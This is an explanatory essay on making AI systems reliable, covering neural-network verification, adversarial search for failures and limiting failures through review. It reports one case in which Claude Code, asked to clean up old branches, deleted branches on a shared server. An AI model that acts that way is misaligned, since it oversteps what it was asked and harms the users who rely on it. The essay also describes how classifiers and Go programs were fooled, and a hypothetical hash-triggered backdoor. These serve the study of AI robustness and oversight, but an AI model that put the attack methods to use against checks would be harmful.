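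The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". Deciding whether some assignment makes every clause true is known to be NP-complete.

Write true as 1, false as 0, and "not $x_2$" as $1 - x_2$. Let $s_j$ be the sum of the three terms in clause $j$. The clause is false exactly when $s_j = 0$, so the output

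$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_j \text{ReLU}(1-s_j)$$

reaches 1 only when every clause is true. A network could cheat by using inputs such as 0.5, so it needs another output to detect them:

$$y_2 = \sum_i \left[\text{ReLU}(x_i) - \text{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\right]$$

For inputs between 0 and 1, $y_2$ is zero if every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. An input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ is therefore a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that could quickly decide for every network whether such an input exists could quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

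The result concerns worst-case networks. In networks trained for real tasks, many neurons stay on or stay off throughout $X$ and never need a split, so the practical question is how large a network verifiers can handle.

### The aircraft networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested their method, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a left turn. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score.

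Engineers could write useful specifications for these networks because the inputs have physical meaning. One of the ten properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed value whenever the intruder is far away and much slower than the system's own aircraft. This property covers a whole region of possible encounters, whereas local robustness covers only the inputs near one example.

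Checking the properties on the networks gives 186 problems. In the original work, some never finished, and the rest took from seconds to days. In 2025 three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

### How far verifiers have come

Those times come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on rented hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2025, seven verifiers competed on 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. But 1,080 of those problems involved networks with only about 4,000 parameters. Results also vary widely from one set to another.

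| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGGNet-16 (images) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| CORA (images) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 180 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
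| ViT (images) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, since α,β-CROWN settled every problem for the largest network in the table. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems allow a change to only a single pixel, which leaves few neurons undecided. The ViT networks are tiny, but they are transformers, the type of network that language models use, and their operations are harder to bound tightly than ReLU. The ViT and CIFAR-100 figures also understate how well the verifier does on typical images, because those sets exclude problems that a basic method could prove.

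The 2026 competition had thirteen verifiers and a harder main track, which included ViT, VGGNet-16 and several other sets that had been optional. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%). SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without branching, settled 1,551.

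Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its two developers had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months. Writing a competitive verifier used to take a research group years, so progress may now depend less on programming effort and more on the difficulty of the problems.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can have faults. The competition organisers catch a false proof when another verifier produces a valid counterexample to the same claim, so a false proof that nobody refutes still counts as correct.

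The α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of problems called SoundnessBench to make such errors easier to catch. Every network in it has a hidden counterexample that standard searches tend to miss. In 2025 α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. Two other verifiers reported proofs for some of the problems. NeuralSAT found 30 counterexamples and reported 12 proofs, and CORA reported 18 proofs. The 12 and 18 proofs were all false. α,β-CROWN's perfect score is less impressive because its own team designed the problems.

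Rounding is another problem, because most proofs treat a network as a formula in exact real numbers, while computers round at every step. The same input can therefore violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another. In 2025 the organisers scored the main track twice. They counted 62 wrong answers when they accepted a counterexample only if it worked exactly on their own machine, and 495 when they allowed a discrepancy of one in a million. Most of these came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and whose developer does not claim that its proofs are sound. The other verifiers had 7 wrong answers under the strict rule and 58 under the lenient one.

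In 2026 α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and 3,164 right ones. By the usual statistics for rare events, that supports a 95% upper bound of about 0.15% on its error rate for problems of this kind, counting only errors that were detected. Among the other entries, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, and a new verifier called Agate gave 955 because of a last-minute bug. A proof from the best verifier is therefore strong evidence, but people still have to measure the verifier's reliability. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to produce proofs that a separate program can check. That program could be much simpler than the verifier, and so easier to trust.

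### From proofs to failure rates

A proof bounds a system's failure rate only as far as $X$ covers the operating distribution. If the specification rules out every failure and the proof is correct, the system can fail only on inputs outside $X$:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(x \notin X)$$

For a controller with a few physical inputs, $X$ can include every state that the designers expect. One VNN-COMP set, cersyve, contains small networks meant to certify that a control system stays safe, and its specifications cover an entire bounded state space. These systems have two to six state variables, and the proofs assume that their equations of motion are correct. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved the specification for six of the twelve networks and refuted it for the other six.

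The bound is almost useless for images, because even if you proved local robustness around 10,000 photographs, the next frame from a car's camera would almost certainly lie outside all of their neighbourhoods.

Researchers can estimate how often a new image will have a provably safe neighbourhood. They run the verifier on a random sample of images and report the share that the network classifies correctly with a proof of robustness. This share is called certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained to make such proofs easier, using 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

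| Change allowed per pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Correct with proof | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 of full brightness | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8/255 of full brightness | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

In the first row, the true share of robust images is between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on how the timeouts would have ended. Requiring robustness to larger changes greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The network in the second row misclassifies 43% of them. A user who doesn't expect deliberate tampering would be better off with a more accurate network and no proof.

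### Language models

Of the competition's problems, the safeNLP ones come closest to conversation. They concern two small networks that classify sentences, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one for medical queries. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers reduce to 30. They then reword the sentence in many ways, convert the rewordings too, and draw the smallest box that contains all the results. The verifier must show that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

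In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647, even though the designers had trained the networks on difficult points from such boxes. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence. The proofs don't rule out every real failure, because a rewording that the designers didn't think of can land outside the box. They also cover only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers.

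Verifying a whole language model is much harder. The ViT networks have at most three layers, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of those problems unsettled, even though each pixel could change by only 1/255 of full brightness. Large language models have dozens of layers and billions of parameters, and they feed each word they produce back in as input for the next. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team published *ZonoGPT*, a method aimed at such models, which they describe in the subtitle as a step "towards" verifying them.

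### Who writes the specification?

Even with faster verifiers, engineers would still have to specify what to prove. An aviation engineer can state when a collision-avoidance system must not report that the way is clear, but nobody can define harmful chatbot replies in a comparable way. A list of forbidden words would block some harmless answers and let some harmful ones through. Harm also depends on how a reply is used, since the same dosage information can help a nurse and endanger someone planning an overdose. A full specification would have to describe people and their circumstances as well as text.

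Developers could train a second model to recognise harmful replies and use it as the specification. A proof would then show that the chatbot never produces a reply that the second model classifies as harmful. But the second model would make mistakes, and its failure rate would have to be measured by testing.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Developers would build a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and write the specification in terms of outcomes in that model. A verifier would then have to show that the system's behaviour leads only to acceptable outcomes. If the world model includes uncertainty, the guarantee is an upper limit on the probability of harm. Each application can have its own world model and list of unacceptable outcomes, so developers don't need a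 single definition of harm.

Electricity grids are one example of how this could work. The ml4acopf problem set in VNN-COMP contains networks that predict how to run a power system. Its designers attached equations that calculate how far each prediction violates physical limits, such as the maximum load on a transmission line, and the verifier has to show that no violation exceeds a set tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier α,β-CROWN settled 63 of the 69 problems in 2025. These networks have at most 680,000 parameters, and the designers acknowledge that the variations in demand they allow do not exactly match physical laws.

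Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that formal verification cannot provide strong guarantees against the threats that worry people most. A proof concerns a symbolic model, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. Dickson contends that nobody has accurate enough models of bodies, societies or the behaviour of a determined attacker, or the detailed initial measurements such models would need.

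The disagreement is mostly about how much of the world people can model well enough. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues can answer that a cautious model need not be exact, as long as it allows for everything that could happen. That is plausible for a power grid, whose equations engineers have tested for a century. It is much less plausible for a conversation, because a cautious model of how people might react to advice would have to allow for almost anything, so almost no reply could be proved safe. The calculated limit on the probability of harm also doesn't cover any possibility the model omits. The case for these guarantees is therefore strongest for narrow, physical tasks. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on the idea in 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed.

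### Joining a proof to a measurement

Engineers can also use a proof that they don't completely trust. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby worked out how to do this for a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe by itself. Channel A is complex and does the full job. Channel B does only what safety requires, and is simple enough that its designers can claim to have proved it perfect, meaning that it will never fail. An assessor then assigns a probability that this claim is wrong.

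Suppose channel A fails on one demand in 10,000, and the assessor thinks there is one chance in 100 that channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect channel B never fails, so this can happen only if B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B is imperfect}) = 10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6}$$

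Multiplying is legitimate here because B either contains a design fault or doesn't, whatever the demand, and knowing which would not change the chance that A fails on the next demand. If both channels only had low failure rates, multiplying those rates could give a figure that is far too low, because a demand that is difficult for one channel is often difficult for the other. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, say that judging how strongly the channels' failures are correlated is essentially as difficult as assessing the whole system from scratch.

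Channel A needs about 30,000 test demands without a failure, while supporting $10^{-6}$ for the whole system by testing alone would take three million. In a driverless car, channel A could be the driving software and channel B the backup stopping system that Zhao and colleagues suggest.

The result holds only if channel B handles every situation in which A's failure would be dangerous, and no shared power supply or sensor can disable both. The specification also has to be right. If it allows a car to stop on a level crossing, channel B can satisfy it and people can still be killed.

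The assessor's two estimates can also be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have been careful or careless. Both probabilities are a fifth of the figures above if the developers were careful, and 1.8 times those figures if they were careless. The averages are still $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$, but the average of the product is $1.64 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 64% higher than the product of the averages.

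Burns and Littlewood argue that engineers can avoid this problem for one kind of failure, a control program missing a deadline. For channel A, they run the program many times and record how long it takes, which can only underestimate the longest possible running time. For channel B, they calculate an upper limit from models of the program and the processor, much as interval bounds give an upper limit on a network's output. Burns and Littlewood argue that the two estimates come from such different evidence that engineers can infer little about one from an error in the other. The calculated limit can still be wrong, for instance if the processor's manual misstates how long an instruction takes.

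The assessor must also justify the figure of one in 100. The most direct evidence would be the fault record of similar channels. By the rule of three, supporting the figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 such channels, none with a dangerous fault. Few industries have built that many comparable systems, so the figure usually comes from expert judgement.

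## The case for searching for failures and removing them

A proof needs a precise statement of what counts as a failure, and nobody can write one for a conversation. But people can often recognise a failure when they see it, and supporters of adversarial search think that is enough for their method. They have an adversary, which can be a person or a program, look for inputs that make the system fail, then train the system on what the adversary finds and search again.

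### Learning with catastrophes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out a general model of learning with catastrophes in 2016. He uses "catastrophe" for the kind of failure that makes a setting high-stakes, such as a driverless car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. In his model, an agent (a system that takes actions) works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did. Christiano scores a training method by how well the trained agent does its job and by the probability that it causes a catastrophe in use. Simulated catastrophes during training carry no penalty.

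The developers also have an oracle, which can tell whether any given transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle might be an analyst who reads transcripts. The analyst is too slow to consult while the agent is working, but can judge episodes that never happened, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the real world.

The oracle has to judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcome. If it marked every crash as catastrophic, no car could pass, because a boulder can fall in front of any driver. Christiano's oracle therefore marks a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a very bad decision in a situation it should have been able to handle. He also assumes that at least one way of behaving avoids catastrophe whatever happens.

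If the developers could consult the oracle as often as they liked, they could run the agent through every possible episode. Whenever the oracle found a catastrophe, they would add the transcript to the training data with a penalty and start again. A competent learner would need only a limited number of these corrections. But there are too many episodes to check. If ten different things can happen at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible episodes, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years.

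Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary that controls the agent's surroundings. Before each real episode, the two play practice games until the adversary has lost $N$ in a row. The adversary wins a game if the transcript is catastrophic, and the agent then trains on that transcript. The adversary trains on both its wins and its losses, so it should get better at causing catastrophes. The method can succeed only if the adversary is at least as good at causing catastrophes as the real world is.

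### Guiding the search with weaker agents

Training an adversary is hard when failures are rare. An algorithm usually improves by comparing better attempts with worse ones, but if 100,000 attempts in a row end without a failure, they all look equally bad.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* avoids this problem by learning from earlier versions of the same agent. An agent fails often early in training, and the developers can record the starting conditions of each episode and whether the agent failed. They then train a second network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To search for failures in the finished agent, they draw a batch of random starting conditions, run the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeat with new batches until the agent fails.

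A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the probability of failure is a product,

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where $g(x)$ is the difficulty of starting conditions $x$ and $h(\theta)$ is the general weakness of the agent at stage $\theta$. Say that the predictor needs 100 examples of failure to learn $g$. A finished agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes would take ten million episodes to supply them. An early version that fails once in 100 would take 10,000. The predictor may still be badly wrong about $h$ for the finished agent, but that doesn't matter, because the search only has to rank starting conditions by difficulty.

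The method was tried on two simulated tasks, with five agents for each. In the first, an agent drove a car round randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall was a failure. In the second, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing, and a fall was a failure.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure at random | Episodes with the predictor | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
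| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The episode counts are also medians. In the humanoid task, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. By the rule of three, a random tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than it took to train the agent. A developer who ran fewer test episodes could easily conclude that the agent never fell.

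The search depends on the finished agent failing in situations like those where its earlier versions failed. If training replaces the old failures with entirely new ones, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong situations. A simpler search in the same experiments reran the exact starting conditions on which the agent had failed in training. This worked better than random testing for most of the humanoid agents, but one agent handled all of the old cases and still fell in others, which shows that training on a failure can remove it and leave similar ones behind.

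### Looking for the likeliest failure

Some failures are not worth finding. In a realistic traffic simulator, an adversary can nearly always cause a crash by making an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, and it hardly ever happens. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore look for the most likely failure.

Their simulator contains the system under test and a set of disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise and the behaviour of other people, each with a known probability. If the disturbances at different moments are independent, their probabilities multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the search looks for the sequence that ends in a failure and has the largest value of

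$$\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$ and $s_t$ is the state of the simulation. Suppose, with invented figures, that two aircraft come too close if one pilot turns the wrong way, which has a probability of one in 1,000, or if three sensor errors coincide, each with a probability of one in 50. The second sequence has a probability of one in 125,000. A search for any failure might return either sequence, while adaptive stress testing should return the pilot's mistake.

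The search builds a tree of possible sequences. It runs more simulations along the branches that have looked promising so far, and some along branches it has rarely tried. It only needs control of the simulator's random numbers, not access to the internals of the system or the simulator, so it can handle much larger systems than formal verification can, but it cannot prove that failures are absent.

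Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, while the American aviation regulator was developing it. They searched for the most likely near-collisions between two and three aircraft and reported them to the development team. They also ran ACAS X alongside the older system it was meant to replace, looking for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Developers can use the same comparison after any update to check for new failures.

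The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities in the simulator. The most likely failure may also account for little of the total failure rate, so repairing it would barely reduce that rate. For example, if one sequence has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in ten million, the others together cause a thousand times as many failures.

### An experiment with injuries in stories

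Simulators can detect a crash or a fall automatically, but Ziegler and colleagues, at the non-profit Redwood Research, chose a task in which people have to judge each case. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce an injury to anyone. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, and they included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

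The team trained a classifier, a language model smaller than the one that wrote the sentences, to score each proposed sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold and had the writing model try again, up to 100 times. The team did not retrain the writing model.

The team looked for the strictest threshold at which readers still liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones, and settled on a remarkably low value, roughly 0.002. At that setting the system threw away more than half of the sentences proposed to it, including many harmless ones, and readers still preferred the filtered sentence in about 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss. Most of the reduction in injuries came from this filtering, which cut the share of sentences containing one from about 2.4% to about 0.003% before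 any adversarial training. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so discarding good sentences does little harm, but the same strictness would reduce quality much more in a task with few right answers.

Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, another language model paraphrased those passages, and people checked the results. In the third, contractors edited injurious passages using software that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. The three rounds added 18,910 labelled passages to the training data.

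| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |
| Minutes per successful attack, with the software | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Minutes per successful attack, without it | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

The brackets are 95% intervals. The drop from 3.0 to 2.2 is far too small to distinguish from chance. Halving the true failure rate would have changed the expected number of misses only from two to one, even though the team had paid for two labels on each of 100,000 random passages. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the intervals are probably too narrow, because a few more misses on prompts that often lead to injuries would greatly raise the estimates.

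Attack time clearly increased. The final classifier also caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier ones, and the passages that fooled it had usually fooled the earlier ones too, so the training had not created many new failures.

Daniel Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an August 2022 podcast interview. He had hoped for a much lower failure rate on ordinary prompts. The contractors had reused a handful of tricks, so the training covered only some of the ways to fool the classifier. He also regretted the broad definition of injury, which filled the data with ambiguous cases. He would now define a catastrophe narrowly and train the system to avoid a wider set of cases around it, as a safety margin.

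The team later said that they had first presented the project too positively and had fallen well short of their aim. In about 40 minutes, one of them used the editing software to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies at once, and the classifier scored it at 0.001, below the threshold. The classifier had barely learned the adversarial examples. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it would have passed more than 99% of a held-out set of them. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing the contractors' style, which would not help against anyone who wrote differently. They had retrained it only once during the last round, so the contractors had little reason to change their tricks.

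### What a failed search shows

If an adversary searches for a long time and finds no failures, the rule of three gives a bound only on how often that adversary succeeds. The bound doesn't apply to the failure rate in use, because the adversary's attempts are not random draws from the operating distribution.

If successful attacks come at random, once every 26 minutes on average, a contractor who searches for an hour will find nothing about 10% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding a failure, the contractor has to search for 78 minutes, three times the average. A different attacker may also do better in the same time. Using the same software, Redwood's researchers found blatant injuries that their contractors had missed.

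Christiano raised a more general difficulty in 2018. Suppose finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. The 10th takes 17 minutes, the 25th just over a year, and the 35th about 1,100 years. A thousand computers searching together would find only about ten more failures than one computer in the same time. The real world is much larger and more varied than any training procedure, so it would expose many failures that the search never could.

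The figure of $2^N$ is only an illustration, but something similar happened in conventional software. Butler and Finelli charted the repairs to a program called A1, where each repair made the next failure about four times as rare under random testing. Adversarial training could avoid this pattern if training on one failure also removed many related ones that nobody had found.

Some failures might leave no clues to guide a search. A hypothetical example from Redwood's paper, quoted on AXRP, is a model that misbehaves whenever the hash of its input starts with a long run of zeros. A hash is a scrambled number calculated from the input, and changing one letter of the input changes it completely, so no input is closer to a failure than any other. If the hash had to start with 30 binary zeros, about one input in a billion would trigger the failure. An adversary could only guess at inputs, but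 a service that answered a billion queries a day would fail about once a day.

An adversary who could examine the model's internals might notice the hash calculation without finding an input that triggers it. Christiano suggests letting adversaries use interpretability tools, or change the network's internal values directly and see whether a catastrophe follows. Those changes need limits, because an adversary who can set the internal values freely can make any network fail.

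### Go programs that lose to weak players

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at settings where KataGo is superhuman. The adversary won by leading KataGo into blunders that a person would avoid, not by playing Go well. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo had this weakness even though Go looks like a good place for adversarial training to succeed, since the rules are exact, a computer can tell who won, and the best programs play far better than any human.

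In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the main attack, called the cyclic attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the adversary's, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attack also works on at least five other strong programs, which suggests a weakness in how all of these programs learn.

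Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest, starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with a ring. The new versions defended well against the original adversary, so a tester who used only that adversary could have concluded that the weakness was gone.

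For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. This is close to what Christiano proposed. In each round, KataGo soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games. To test the result, the researchers also trained an adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds.

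| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, new adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |

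KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, and the others from Tseng and colleagues. The May 2024 version did worse than its predecessor when searching 65,536 positions per move, but it faced a different adversary, so it wasn't necessarily weaker. In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid it from taking them back.

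The new adversary needed less than 5% of the compute used to train the program it beat. It rediscovered the cyclic attack in a slightly different form. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against because the same advice works for all of them, but KataGo had not learned the general rule even after training on thousands of examples.

The third defence used a different type of network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, but cyclic attacks beat it too. They now suspect self-play, the usual training method, in which a program plays only against copies of itself. Both sides then misjudge rings of stones in the same way, so neither exploits the other's mistake.

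### Raising the cost of an attack

Supporters of search can reply that a defence is useful if it makes failures harder to find, even when some remain. In computer security, for example, most operating systems probably contain flaws that would let a stranger take control, but finding one takes more skill than most attackers have. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes this comparison and accepts that defences have made attacks on learned systems harder too. But the paper, from March 2023, also notes that exploiting these systems was often "alarmingly easy", and that its authors knew of none doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

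The reply is stronger for some results than for others. After nine rounds of training, KataGo was harder to beat than the original when both searched deeply, and the fresh adversary needed about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor to win 60% of games against a fairly shallow search. That would put off a casual attacker, but an increase from 13 minutes to 26 probably would not.

However, only the first attacker has to do all the work of finding a failure. Once someone has described it, others can copy it, as human players did with the cyclic attack. A developer who wants to keep attacks difficult therefore has to find and repair new failures faster than attackers can share them. KataGo's developer has been doing this since late 2022, adding new positions to the training games as researchers and online players discover them.

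When nobody is attacking a system, what matters is how often it fails in ordinary use. Redwood's adversarial training did not measurably reduce that rate, perhaps because its contractors could write passages quite unlike anything the story model would produce. The driving and humanoid searches were limited to starting conditions that the agents would meet anyway, so every failure they found could happen in normal operation. A developer worried about accidents would do better with that kind of search, provided that the simulator resembles the world in which the system will work.

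## The case for accepting failures and limiting their cost

Some failures will remain in a complicated system however long developers search for them. Supporters of limiting the harm from failures argue that a failure matters only because of the harm it does. An operator who can't make failures rarer may still be able to make each one less harmful, for example by catching it before it reaches anyone or by making it easy to undo.

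### When a system is worth using

Suppose that a system fails at a task with probability $q$, that each success is worth $b$ dollars and that each failure costs $c$ dollars. The average value of a task is then

$$V = (1-q)\,b - q\,c$$

which is zero when

$$q = \frac{b}{b+c}$$

If each invoice a program pays correctly is worth $10, and each wrong payment costs $1,000 to fix, the program breaks even at a failure rate of 10/1,010, or about 1%. At a failure rate of 2%, it loses an average of $10.20 per invoice.

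Now add a reviewer who looks at every payment before it goes out. The review costs $r = 3$ dollars and catches a share $d = 0.9$ of the failures. A failure that the reviewer catches earns nothing and costs nothing more, so

$$V_{\text{review}} = (1-q)\,b - q(1-d)\,c - r$$

At a failure rate of 2%, this comes to 9.80 − 2.00 − 3.00, or $4.80 per invoice. The same program is now worth using, and would remain so at any failure rate up to 6.4%.

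Review prevents an average loss of $qdc$ and costs $r$, so it pays only while $q$ is above $r/(dc)$. In the example, that threshold is 3/900, or 0.33%.

| Failure rate | Value without review | Value with review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$40.50 | $1.50 |
| 2% | −$10.20 | $4.80 |
| 1% | −$0.10 | $5.90 |
| 0.33% | $6.63 | $6.63 |
| 0.1% | $8.99 | $6.89 |
| 0.01% | $9.90 | $6.99 |

Cutting the failure rate from 2% to 0.4% makes the program more valuable but doesn't reduce the reviewing, because someone still has to look at every invoice. The operator can stop reviewing every invoice only if the failure rate is below 0.33%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low requires checking about 900 invoices in a row and finding them all correct.

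A single figure for $c$ hides large differences between failures. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, contrasts a wrong letter in a paragraph with an amount of 1,250.00 misread as 12,500.00. He proposes separate limits for errors in critical fields, such as amounts and account numbers, so that accuracy elsewhere can't offset them. He also counts how often reviewers change a correct output to a wrong one. If that happened to one correct invoice in 1,000, it would add about a dollar to the cost of each review and raise the error rate at which review breaks even from 0.33% to 0.45%.

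### How long to check

Reviewers also choose how carefully to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the time needed to find an error, if there is one, follows an exponential distribution with mean $\kappa$. Measure all costs in minutes, and let $R$ be the time it takes to repair an error. After $V$ minutes of checking, the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is $q\,e^{-V/\kappa}$. One more minute of checking finds it with a probability of about $1/\kappa$ and saves $c-R$ minutes. A sensible reviewer stops when the expected saving from another minute falls to one minute, which happens when

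$$q\,e^{-V/\kappa} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

The right-hand side does not contain $q$. If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and one that slips through causes a loss equivalent to 600 minutes, the reviewer stops when the chance of a remaining error is 0.85%. Checking a draft takes about 12 minutes if the system makes errors in 10% of drafts, and less than a minute if it makes them in 1%. The better system saves time, but just as many errors get through. Fewer get through only once the system's error rate is below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worth the time.

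This result depends on the exponential distribution and on the reviewer knowing the system's true error rate. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are will check too little. In Lijo's example, if the true error rate is above 8.5%, such a reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors.

Lijo tried this on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each of a set of short financial briefs. When he told it the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used a single model with costs stated in its instructions, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

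### Reviewing part of the output

Review takes less work if people can safely skip some outputs. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimated how many they could skip while leaving errors in no more than 1% of the extracted items. It tested four language models on each of six kinds of document work common in financial firms, such as extracting the terms of a fund or reconciling two statements.

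When the models gave only their answers, a reviewer could not tell which were doubtful and had to check all of them. When the models also had to cite a source passage and state their confidence in each answer, the reviewer could start with the least confident answers and stop after checking 49% of them all. Ahuja set the stopping point using half of the cases and tested it on the other half, where the errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task. Having the models check their own work reduced the share the reviewer had to check to 44%, but the errors then stayed within the limit in 16 of the 20 combinations.

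These calculations assume an ideal reviewer who corrects every mistake in the answers they inspect. Most of the documents were also synthetic and cleaner than real ones. In one task, summarising real filings, the models' stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, so skipping review of the confident answers would be little better than skipping review at random.

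### Reversible actions

An operator can also reduce $c$ directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that lets the assistant edit files inside a project unchecked, because programmers keep such files under version control, which can restore earlier versions. A second language model checks riskier actions, such as commands that reach outside the project, before they run. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the assistant to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and it deleted branches on a shared server.

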